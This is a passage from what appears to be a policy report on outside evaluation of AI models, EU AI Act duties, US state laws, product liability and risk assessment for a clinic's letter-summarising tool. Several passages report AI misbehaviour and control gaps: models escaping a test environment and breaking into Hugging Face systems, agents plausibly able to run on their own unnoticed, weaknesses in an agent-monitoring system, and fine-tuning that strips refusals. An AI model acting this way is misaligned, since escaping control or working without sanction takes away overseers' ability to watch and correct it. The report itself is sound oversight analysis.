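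| Government institutes | Early access to some models, occasionally with the written reasoning | The same as private evaluators, with lasting access | Taxpayers |
| Auditors | Very little so far | Records, staff and systems across the whole company | Usually the company under audit |

Academics can test a lot with ordinary access. A university could use a normal customer account, a set of letters and some doctors' time to test whether a model leaves allergies out of medical letters. But terms of service can obstruct such work, as they did for *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Academics also tend to study well-known models. Most of the outside studies that Reuel and colleagues found concerned American models, followed by Chinese ones, so a firm that builds on a little-known model may find that nobody has studied it.

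Government institutes don't depend on a developer's fees. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Both belong to a ten-member international network that finished its first guidance on good evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the checking, because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology. They propose that private auditors do the checking while governments set the rules and punish negligence, as in finance.

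Private evaluators have had the most varied access. At the start of 2026, they usually had no more than a few weeks with a new model, and often only days. Some faced strict request limits or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through a test. A developer might also switch to a weaker version when its servers were busy, without telling the evaluators. Test results can then come from a mixture of two models, neither of which may be the one customers get.

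METR obtained much more in February and March 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR also stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This is useful because readers who see only the public version can't judge whether the missing passages matter.

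An auditor tests the model, as an evaluator does, but also checks whether the company does what it claims, for instance whether the people who approved a release had seen the failed tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

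### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees do, and usually work in its offices. Other industries have long done this. For example, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at embedded assessment in AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that nobody there had known about. METR thought some would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

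The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

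Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with continuing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised them access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Continuous assessment would let evaluators check whether a repair lasts. But people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise each other, and employees may move awkward conversations to places the evaluators can't see. The paper suggests that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

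### What independence requires

Financial audits can fail when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed a similar problem in aviation, as the manufacturer controlled too much of the certification.

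The market for auditing leading AI developers would be tiny. An audit firm that worked for four of them and charged each the same would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one and lost the contract. The pressure to please clients could be reduced if all the developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

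Free access also makes evaluators dependent on developers. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it free use of their models for its evaluations and research. This is practical because testing a leading model thoroughly can be expensive, but the companies can withdraw that access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms that would limit this power. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they publish, and companies should be able to redact material only temporarily and for reasons such as privacy, security and trade secrets. Companies should also invite several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits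 and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The EU's AI Office, which can now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, is turning similar ideas into a scoring system. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, the office would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts generally responded well but asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The office published its response in October and said that this was its current view and may change.

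The AI Office has scheduled a workshop on embedded evaluators for January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what access these evaluators should have, how long a developer may delay publication, and whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies. It also asks how to judge an evaluator's record when confidentiality agreements cover most of it. This is difficult for newcomers, because the organisations with the best access may also have the most work they can't show anyone.

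### The White House accord

In September 2026, six American developers signed a separate voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

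The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

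This is a step forward, because most outside checks so far have covered only a model or one part of a company's systems. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract. Companies must also hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. Those standards are the company's own, so an auditor can truthfully report compliance with a standard that was too weak.

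The promises are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding. For now, a software firm that buys from one of the six can ask who the auditor is, what the audit covers, and whether customers will see at least a summary.

### Too few, too dependent or too late?

Even with all these plans in place, outside evaluators may not make much difference. Only a handful of private organisations do in-depth work on leading models, and they have a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release.

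But the number of people needed is not enormous. If six companies each released four major versions a year, and a review took five people two months, the reviews would take

6 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 240 person-months a year

or 20 people working full time. Three independent teams for every version would need 60 people. Continuous assessments would need more, and experienced evaluators are hard to find, but companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model could afford to pay for them. The harder part is to pay them without controlling them.

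The more serious objection is that reviewers depend on the developer. In most cases the developer decides whether a review takes place, when it starts and what it covers. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect good results. Published reviews could then look reassuring even if every reviewer was honest, because reviewers never saw the worrying cases.

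Evaluators have criticised companies that gave them access. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale. Its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research also cast doubt on the company's claim to be below its own threshold. But these cases don't show how companies would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a profitable release. A right of access that the developer could not withdraw would protect evaluators better than the developer's goodwill.

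The objection about timing is strongest for academic work, because the developer may have replaced a model by the time a peer-reviewed study of it appears. When evaluators test a model before release, a later update can make their conclusions out of date within days or weeks. Embedded evaluators could reduce both problems. They could also examine versions saved during training, because bad behaviour that was visible halfway through training may no longer be visible in the finished model.

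A late check still has some value. Testers who know about a fault in one version know where to look in the next, and a company has more reason to find its own mistakes first if it expects outsiders to find them eventually. But a late check cannot protect a patient whose doctor relied on the faulty version before anyone found the fault.

Evaluators with privileged access mostly study biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception, while academics study bias and unequal performance, usually with no more access than a customer. Nobody in either group has a particular duty to measure how often a model omits a patient's allergy from a letter, even though this test needs no privileged access. A hospital association could pay a university to run the test on every major model and repeat it for each new version.

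### What only the developer can supply

Outsiders can't establish some facts about a model, however many of them there are. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, the conditions of the people who labelled it, what the model cost and which infrastructure it ran on. Outsiders can estimate a model's energy use from its size and speed, but they need the developer's records to get a proper figure. Even the developer may lack some of the information needed to assess a model's environmental impact. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal their data centre's postcode, which makes it hard to work out the emissions from its electricity.

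For a risk assessment, the most important of these facts concern the tests. Only the developer knows how many tests it ran, which results it left out, and whether the questions had appeared in the training data. It also knows when and why it changed a hosted model, and it holds the complaints it has received and the records of its internal incidents. An outsider who repeats a test every week may notice that a model has changed, but usually can't tell whether the cause was new training, a different filter or a cheaper way of running it.

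An outsider can still check much of what the developer supplies. For example, an auditor can test a claim that the training data excludes certain documents by reading a random sample. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 documents has about a 95% chance of catching a breach that affects one document in 100. The developer must not choose the sample, and the auditor must be sure that it comes from the data actually used for training. Financial auditors face the same problem with invoices, and Brundage and colleagues note that these auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

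The firm behind the letter tool might most like to know whether the developer ever tested the model on medical summaries and left a bad result out of the system card. The firm couldn't learn this by querying the model, but an auditor with access to the complete test logs could find out in an afternoon.

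## What does the law require developers to assess and to pass on?

European Union law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. Only developers of the most capable models must also assess risks, and only large-scale risks. Developers must give information to companies that build on their models, but it does not have to include test results. In the United States, state laws require the largest developers to publish what they do about possible catastrophes. A developer can follow all of these rules without measuring how often its model leaves an allergy out of a medical letter.

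### What every developer owes under EU law

The EU's AI Act calls the developer of a model its provider. Recital 101, in the Act's preamble, gives these companies "a particular role and responsibility" because others build products on their models and need to understand them. The binding duties are in Article 53, which the European Commission publishes in its current form on its AI Act Service Desk. Every provider has to:

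- keep technical documentation of the model, and hand it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities when they ask;
- give companies that plan to build the model into an AI system enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The technical documentation must cover how the developer tested the model and what the results were, but Article 53 doesn't name any test the developer must run or any risk it must look for. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, reads the article as also requiring developers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but the article contains neither those words nor any general duty to foresee harm.

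Developers of open models have fewer duties. If a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence, the first two duties don't apply unless the model has systemic risk. A software firm that builds its letter tool on a small open model therefore has no right under Article 53 to an explanation of that model, including what it does badly. The firm can still test the model itself and read the public summary of the training content, which even these developers must publish.

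### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date, standardised methods, including tests in which people attack it. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

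The duty to assess systemic risks is the only duty in the Act to assess the risks of a general-purpose model itself. It covers systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, but a missed allergy at a clinic would rarely count as one.

Most of these developers have signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which has less legal force than a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Authorities must presume that a company following such a standard complies with the duties it covers, but they don't have to presume this of a company following the Code. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirmed this in July 2026. It amended the AI Act and describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

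Until a harmonised standard exists, a signatory can use the Code to argue that it complies, while other developers must show that they have met their duties in another adequate way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. In May, Meta was the best-known developer that had not signed.

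### Who gets to see the test results?

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation. Annex XI covers what the authorities can request, and Annex XII covers what companies building on the model must receive.

| Information | Authorities, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, size and licence | Yes | Yes |
| How to connect the model to a product | Yes | Yes, including the maximum length of inputs |
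| Training and test data | Type, source and amount, and checks for bias or unsuitable data | Type, source and how the developer selected and cleaned the data |
| Training methods and design choices | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes, with a detailed account if the model has systemic risk | Not listed |
| Measures for adversarial testing | If the model has systemic risk | Not listed |

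The software firm would learn how long a letter the model can take in and roughly where its training data came from. It might also learn what kind of data the developer used for testing, but not necessarily how the model performed in those tests.

But the annex is only a minimum. Article 53 separately requires developers to give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A firm could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing at least some of its test results. The developer could reply that the same article protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Both arguments are plausible, but the firm's is stronger for a result such as an error rate on long documents, which reveals little about how the developer made the model.

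The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a form on which developers can record the required information in one place. The final Code kept the form, which marks which entries are for companies building on the model and which are only for the authorities. Signatories also promise to answer when these companies request further information they need, normally within 14 days. The letter-tool firm should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the developer has tested the model on medical summaries, rather than wait for a document that may not cover them.

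Signatories with the most capable models send the AI Office a Model Report containing the evidence a customer would most want to see, but the public gets at most a summary of the report.

Many developers publish more than Annex XII requires. Anthropic's system cards, for example, contain dozens of test results that any customer can read. But developers can shorten voluntary documents at any time, and several have shortened their reporting on bias. A firm that relies on such results should keep a copy and use its contract to require results from the same tests for each new version.

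The firm could not learn its tool's omission rate even from full disclosure if the developer had never run a relevant test. The law leaves the firm to find out the rate itself, with documentation that mostly describes what the model is.

### When does retraining make a company a provider?

A software firm that trains a model further might become the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its 2025 guidelines help companies work out whether this applies to them. The guidelines set the threshold for the further training at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the firm can't find out how much was used, it takes a third of the Act's general thresholds instead, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model with systemic risk and 3 × 10²² for any other.

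Very few firms will get near this line. A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Retraining all the weights of a model doesn't change how many there are, so the firm's share of the original computing power is roughly its number of tokens divided by the developer's. Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and the firm retrains it on 100,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each:

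100 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1/150,000

To reach one third, the firm would need 5 trillion tokens, or five billion letters.

In the experiment with a booking company's customer messages, retraining on only 5,000 pairs removed most of the models' strong refusals. Under the guidelines, the company that did this would not be the provider of a new model. The original developer would not have to assess the altered version either, unless it could foresee a systemic risk from such changes.

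According to Teichmann, the preamble requires a company that crosses the threshold to document only what it changed, and the company can rely on the original developer's documents for the rest. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties in Article 55, so it must evaluate the modified model and assess its systemic risks.

### What changes for high-risk products

The software firm is the provider of its letter tool, whether or not it retrains the model. Its duties depend on whether the Act classes the tool as high-risk. The Act does so for listed uses, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and for some products that other EU safety laws regulate, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

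Medical device law may not cover the letter tool if the firm sells it only to save reading time, but it probably does if the firm sells it to guide treatment. The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which is used to help decide when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. The term now excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, but still covers AI whose failure would endanger health. Because the letter tool can hide an allergy, the firm would be unwise to rely on the exclusion for convenience.

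The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test it and document it, which it can't do without help from the company that supplies the model. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Since July 2026 it has expressly mentioned suppliers of AI models. The article exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. Covering these models is reasonable in principle, but a firm that downloads one from a public website may have no one to sign an agreement with.

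This duty is much more useful to the letter-tool firm than Annex XII. The firm could ask for the results on long documents, a test version of each update, or a warning before the developer retires a model. The Omnibus also made breaches of the duty punishable by a fine. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help small firms.

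Article 25 also covers a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. Suppose a bank buys a general-purpose chat assistant and uses it to score loan applications. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The assistant's original provider has to cooperate by sharing documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving the bank access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably add that statement to their terms.

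Deployers, such as hospitals and banks, have narrower duties. Under Article 26, they must follow a high-risk system's instructions for use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* states that they must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Teichmann adds that they must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before introducing such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

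Before using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The duty covers the Act's list of high-risk uses but not regulated products, so a clinic would not have to do this assessment for a letter tool that was high-risk only as a medical device. Deployers can refer to an assessment they have already made under data protection law instead of repeating it.

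None of the duties in Articles 25 to 27 applies yet. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

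A high-risk system that a company launches before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. If it does, a product built on a hosted model may lose its exemption quite soon, because developers retire old versions.

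### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, access and test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

In its description of the new powers, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It keeps the formal powers, including fines, for cases where these talks are not enough. It had already held such talks during the year before enforcement began.

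According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose company represents model developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The requests came early for a new regulator, but a request for information is not a decision that a company's risk assessment was too weak.

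Staffing may be the main limit on enforcement. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. When the Commission began enforcing its rules for very large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year, even though that team was larger and had experience of competition cases.

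The software firm can complain directly to the European Commission about the model's developer. Article 89 gives this right to companies that build AI systems on a model, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. The firm has to explain why it qualifies, which rule it thinks the developer has broken, and what happened. It can write in any official EU language and attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, and the published procedure sets no deadline for a decision.

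The complaint channel suits a simple failure, such as a developer refusing to supply the information in Annex XII. It works much less well when a firm suspects poor testing, because the developer holds the evidence. A small firm may also hesitate to complain, even in confidence, about a supplier it can't easily replace.

The clinic can't use this channel because it only uses the tool. It would normally have to complain to a national authority, since the AI Office mainly supervises AI systems whose provider also made the model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement will depend on member states giving their authorities enough resources. If the clinic's complaint turned out to be about the model, the national authority would need the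 AI Office's help to investigate.

### American laws and the British alternative

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessment, its results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

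Unlike the EU's confidential reports, that summary is one the letter-tool firm could read without asking anyone, but it would find little there about letters. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something such as help with weapons, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A fault that injured one patient in each of 60 clinics would not count.

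New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Both states rely on public officials to enforce these duties, so a customer who received a misleading summary would have to sue under another law.

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closer to requiring what the clinic needs. It covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. Developers had to tell deployers about the training data, the system's known limitations and, unlike under Annex XII, how they had evaluated its performance and risk of discrimination. Lawmakers then postponed the act from February to June 2026 while they worked on a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of what a legislature can require than as a guide to companies'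 current duties.

The US government also gets information as a customer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain the developer's rules on acceptable use, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The aim was to check that models were truthful and politically neutral, not to assess their safety in general. Still, an agency can get documents without waiting for a regulator by making them a condition of purchase, whereas the clinic's purchase is too small to secure them this way.

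Britain instead relies on existing regulators to apply existing law to AI in their own fields, an approach Teichmann describes as driven by context. For example, the medicines regulator would look at the letter tool if it counted as a medical device. This puts the assessment close to where the harm happens. But a regulator of medical devices has no special right to inspect a general-purpose model that also writes computer games, and the firm seeking approval can only pass on what the developer has told it. Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that the British government was also expected to propose duties for developers of the most powerful models.

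### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

In the EU, an injured patient would seek compensation mainly under the new Product Liability Directive, because the AI Act doesn't provide it. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

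Suppose the letter tool omits a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient suffers €300,000 in harm. The patient can claim against the software firm as the tool's manufacturer. If the model was a defective component and made the tool defective, the patient can also claim against the model's developer. When both are liable, either may have to pay the full €300,000 and then try to recover a share from the other.

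The patient would still have to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nobody knows whether a court would consider a tool defective if it makes one serious omission in 1,000 summaries. The firm might point out that its instructions told doctors to read the original letter. The patient might reply that the firm had advertised the tool as a way to avoid reading it.

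A patient would find it almost impossible to prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. A patient who sues after an injury could therefore see test results that the software firm had no clear right to see when it built the tool. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, as long as the patient shows this is likely.

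The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If a bank's AI system wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would need another legal basis for a claim. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to bring claims for carelessness involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. The clinic is not a manufacturer, so its responsibility for the doctor's mistake depends on national medical law.

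A company that modifies a model can become liable for the model as well as for its own product. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the liability directive and as its provider under the AI Act. Using one test for both would be simpler for companies. But if that test were the Commission's one-third rule, a firm that ruined a model's safeguards with a few thousand examples would not count as the model's manufacturer, though it would still be liable for its own finished product.

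Contracts determine much of what happens next. Neither company can use a contract to escape its liability to the patient under the directive, but they can generally divide the cost between themselves. Software suppliers often limit what they will pay a business customer to the fees from the previous 12 months. If the letter-tool firm pays the developer €30,000 a year, such a limit would work like this:

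compensation to the patient: €300,000

most the firm can recover from the developer: €30,000

left for the firm: €270,000

The firm could bear nine-tenths of the cost even if the model caused all of the harm. Courts in some countries will strike down an unfair term between businesses, but a small firm can't count on that. It would do better to insure itself, and to check before signing whether the insurer excludes AI. The developer has less reason to look for faults when its customers will pay for the damage. A patient who sued the developer directly would restore some of that incentive, because the contract's limit on liability doesn't bind the patient.

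### Has the EU put the duties in the right place?

Teichmann defends the general division of duties, and argues that a company's duties should depend on its control, its ability to foresee harm, its benefit and its capability. The company that trains a model should therefore be responsible for its design, and the companies that adapt and use it should be responsible for what happens in their own setting. This fits the clinic's case quite well, because the clinic can't retrain the model and the developer can't make a doctor read the original letter.

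The division works only if developers pass information downstream, and the Act's requirements for this are weak. Teichmann expects the developer's documentation to list known risks, failures and test results for different groups of people, like the model cards that researchers proposed in 2019. Annex XII requires none of these. An integrator that receives only the required minimum would have to start its risk assessment with little more than a technical description.

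Some critics think the Act leaves too much to the original developer, whose safety work downstream developers can undo. But downstream developers number in the thousands and range from individuals to multinationals, so one set of duties would hardly suit them all. Williams and colleagues would regulate a downstream developer only if it had probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level and regulation would help.

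The main merit of the one-third rule is that it is easy to apply. A firm with four staff can divide two numbers, but it can't run a full safety assessment just to find out whether it needs one. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a threshold for computing power with a structured review of what could go wrong after the change. This would catch the small but dangerous modifications that the present rule misses, but it would take more work and cause more arguments about borderline cases. A short list of warning signs, such as retraining that reduces refusals or a new use in medicine, might be a reasonable compromise.

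Hacker and Holweg also want the developer to test the original model under general conditions and publish the results, and the company adapting it to test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the adapted version went wrong, the same input could be run through an unaltered copy of the original. If the original handled the input properly, the fault would probably lie in the adaptation.

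Comparing outputs with the original model's is sensible for a fault that appears every time, but less useful for one that comes and goes. If the original model, given the same letter repeatedly, omits the allergy once in 20 attempts on average, a single comparison would miss the fault 95% of the time, and 20 comparisons would still miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The method also needs somebody to keep the original version available, which the developer of a hosted model may not do for long enough to settle a lawsuit.

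Businesses had the opposite complaint, that the rules were too heavy and came before the standards that would explain them. The Digital Omnibus reflects much of this complaint, and companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist. But because of the delay, for at least another year developers have to document their models while nobody has to sign the agreements that would give makers of high-risk products the most useful information. The software firm can ask for such an agreement now, but the developer can refuse.

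The EU could fix the gap in Annex XII without rewriting the Act. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the annex to keep up with technology, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission could add a requirement to share the results of tests relevant to common uses, along with the model version tested and the test conditions. Developers already have to keep their evaluation results for the authorities, so sending customers the ones that are safe to share would take little extra work. Developers would have to run new tests only if the Commission also specified which uses to test. Summarising documents would be a good first choice.

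## What must deployers still assess, and how can they do it with limited means?

Deployers must still assess what they use a tool for, whom it affects, what harm an error would do and how their staff use the output. A small organisation can do much of this in a few weeks, mainly by studying its own work. It can't rule out rare errors in that time, so it also needs a way to catch them.

A London doctors' practice has already had the kind of failure the imaginary clinic worries about. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties whose practice used an AI tool called Annie to summarise incoming documents. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and named the sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff spotted the mistake,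 got distracted while correcting it and saved the original version. The man then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening.

A health service representative called this a one-off human error. Another health worker told Nolan, more usefully, that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. No developer could have learned from testing its model that a distracted person would save the wrong file.

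### What only the deployer can find out

Some of the questions the clinic must answer are about its patients and require no knowledge of AI. A summary that omits a request for a blood test is more dangerous if many patients take blood thinners. A missed allergy is less dangerous if patients usually see a doctor who remembers it.

It is harder to predict how staff will use the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Finding an allergy in a letter is easier than reading a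 mammogram, so the clinic's staff may do better, but they too would probably see a long run of good summaries first.

Staff can also ignore a tool. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The clinic can learn whether its own staff rely on a tool too much or ignore it only by watching them.

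### Seven steps for a small clinic

The clinic can work through the assessment in order, and decide at each step what result would make it stop or narrow the use:

| Step | What the clinic does | Reason to stop or narrow the use |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the use | Writes one page on which letters go in, who reads the summaries and what they do next | Nobody has time to check the summaries |
| Select the risks | Lists the errors that could hurt its patients | An error could reach a patient before anyone sees it |
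| Read the system card | Compares the developer's assumptions with its own page, and asks about the gaps | The software firm won't name the model or announce changes |
| Test | Runs 300 recent letters through the tool | The tool makes more serious errors than doctors reading at their usual speed |
| Limit the use | Leaves out kinds of letter that it could not test | Too few letters remain to make the tool worthwhile |
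| Monitor | Logs every serious error | Three serious errors in one week |
| Test again | Reruns the same letters after each update | The new version omits facts that the old one included |

For the first two steps, the clinic can borrow from a method developed at IBM and described in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with how the model will be used, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The first questionnaire covers the problem to solve, the people who will use the output, anyone else it could affect, the input data, and whether outsiders could attack the system. Someone who knows the clinic but has no technical training could fill it in. Another questionnaire covers the model's training data and needs a data scientist, so the software firm should complete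 it.

If neither the developer's documents nor public tests cover a risk, Piorkowski and colleagues would also keep it on the list, because no evidence rules it out. The clinic would therefore treat omissions from long letters as an open risk unless somebody had tested for them. Its full list might consist of a summary filed under the wrong patient, a false or missing diagnosis, a missing allergy, a wrong medicine or dose, and a missed request for action. Abusive language could go near the bottom of the list.

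IBM's questionnaires have had little testing. They cover five risks, rely on the judgement of five specialists, and come with one worked example, an imaginary chatbot at a tourist attraction. But the larger catalogue behind them has been used more widely, and *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) reports that many business customers have used it. The paper also describes a companion tool in which a language model picks out the risks relevant to a particular use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks the atlas among the most practical published frameworks, though this ranking isn't fully independent, because IBM's software includes the Eticas taxonomy. Neither paper shows that users of the atlas had fewer accidents.

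An older method, proposed in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), uses a public card for each risk. The card describes the harm, who could suffer it and what must happen for it to occur, and includes a sample prompt and a harmful answer. Assessors choose the cards that fit the use, try to provoke each failure by hand, and record both failed and successful attempts.

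The clinic could write a card for a missing allergy. The patient would be harmed only if a doctor prescribed without opening the letter, and the card's sample could be a letter that mentions the allergy only in a footnote. Writing down what must happen before the harm occurs shows the clinic where to put a check. Derczynski and colleagues published a starter set of cards in English, with examples from models now long out of date. They did not try the cards in a working organisation, and they left it to volunteers to keep the collection current.

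### Questions for the software firm and the developer

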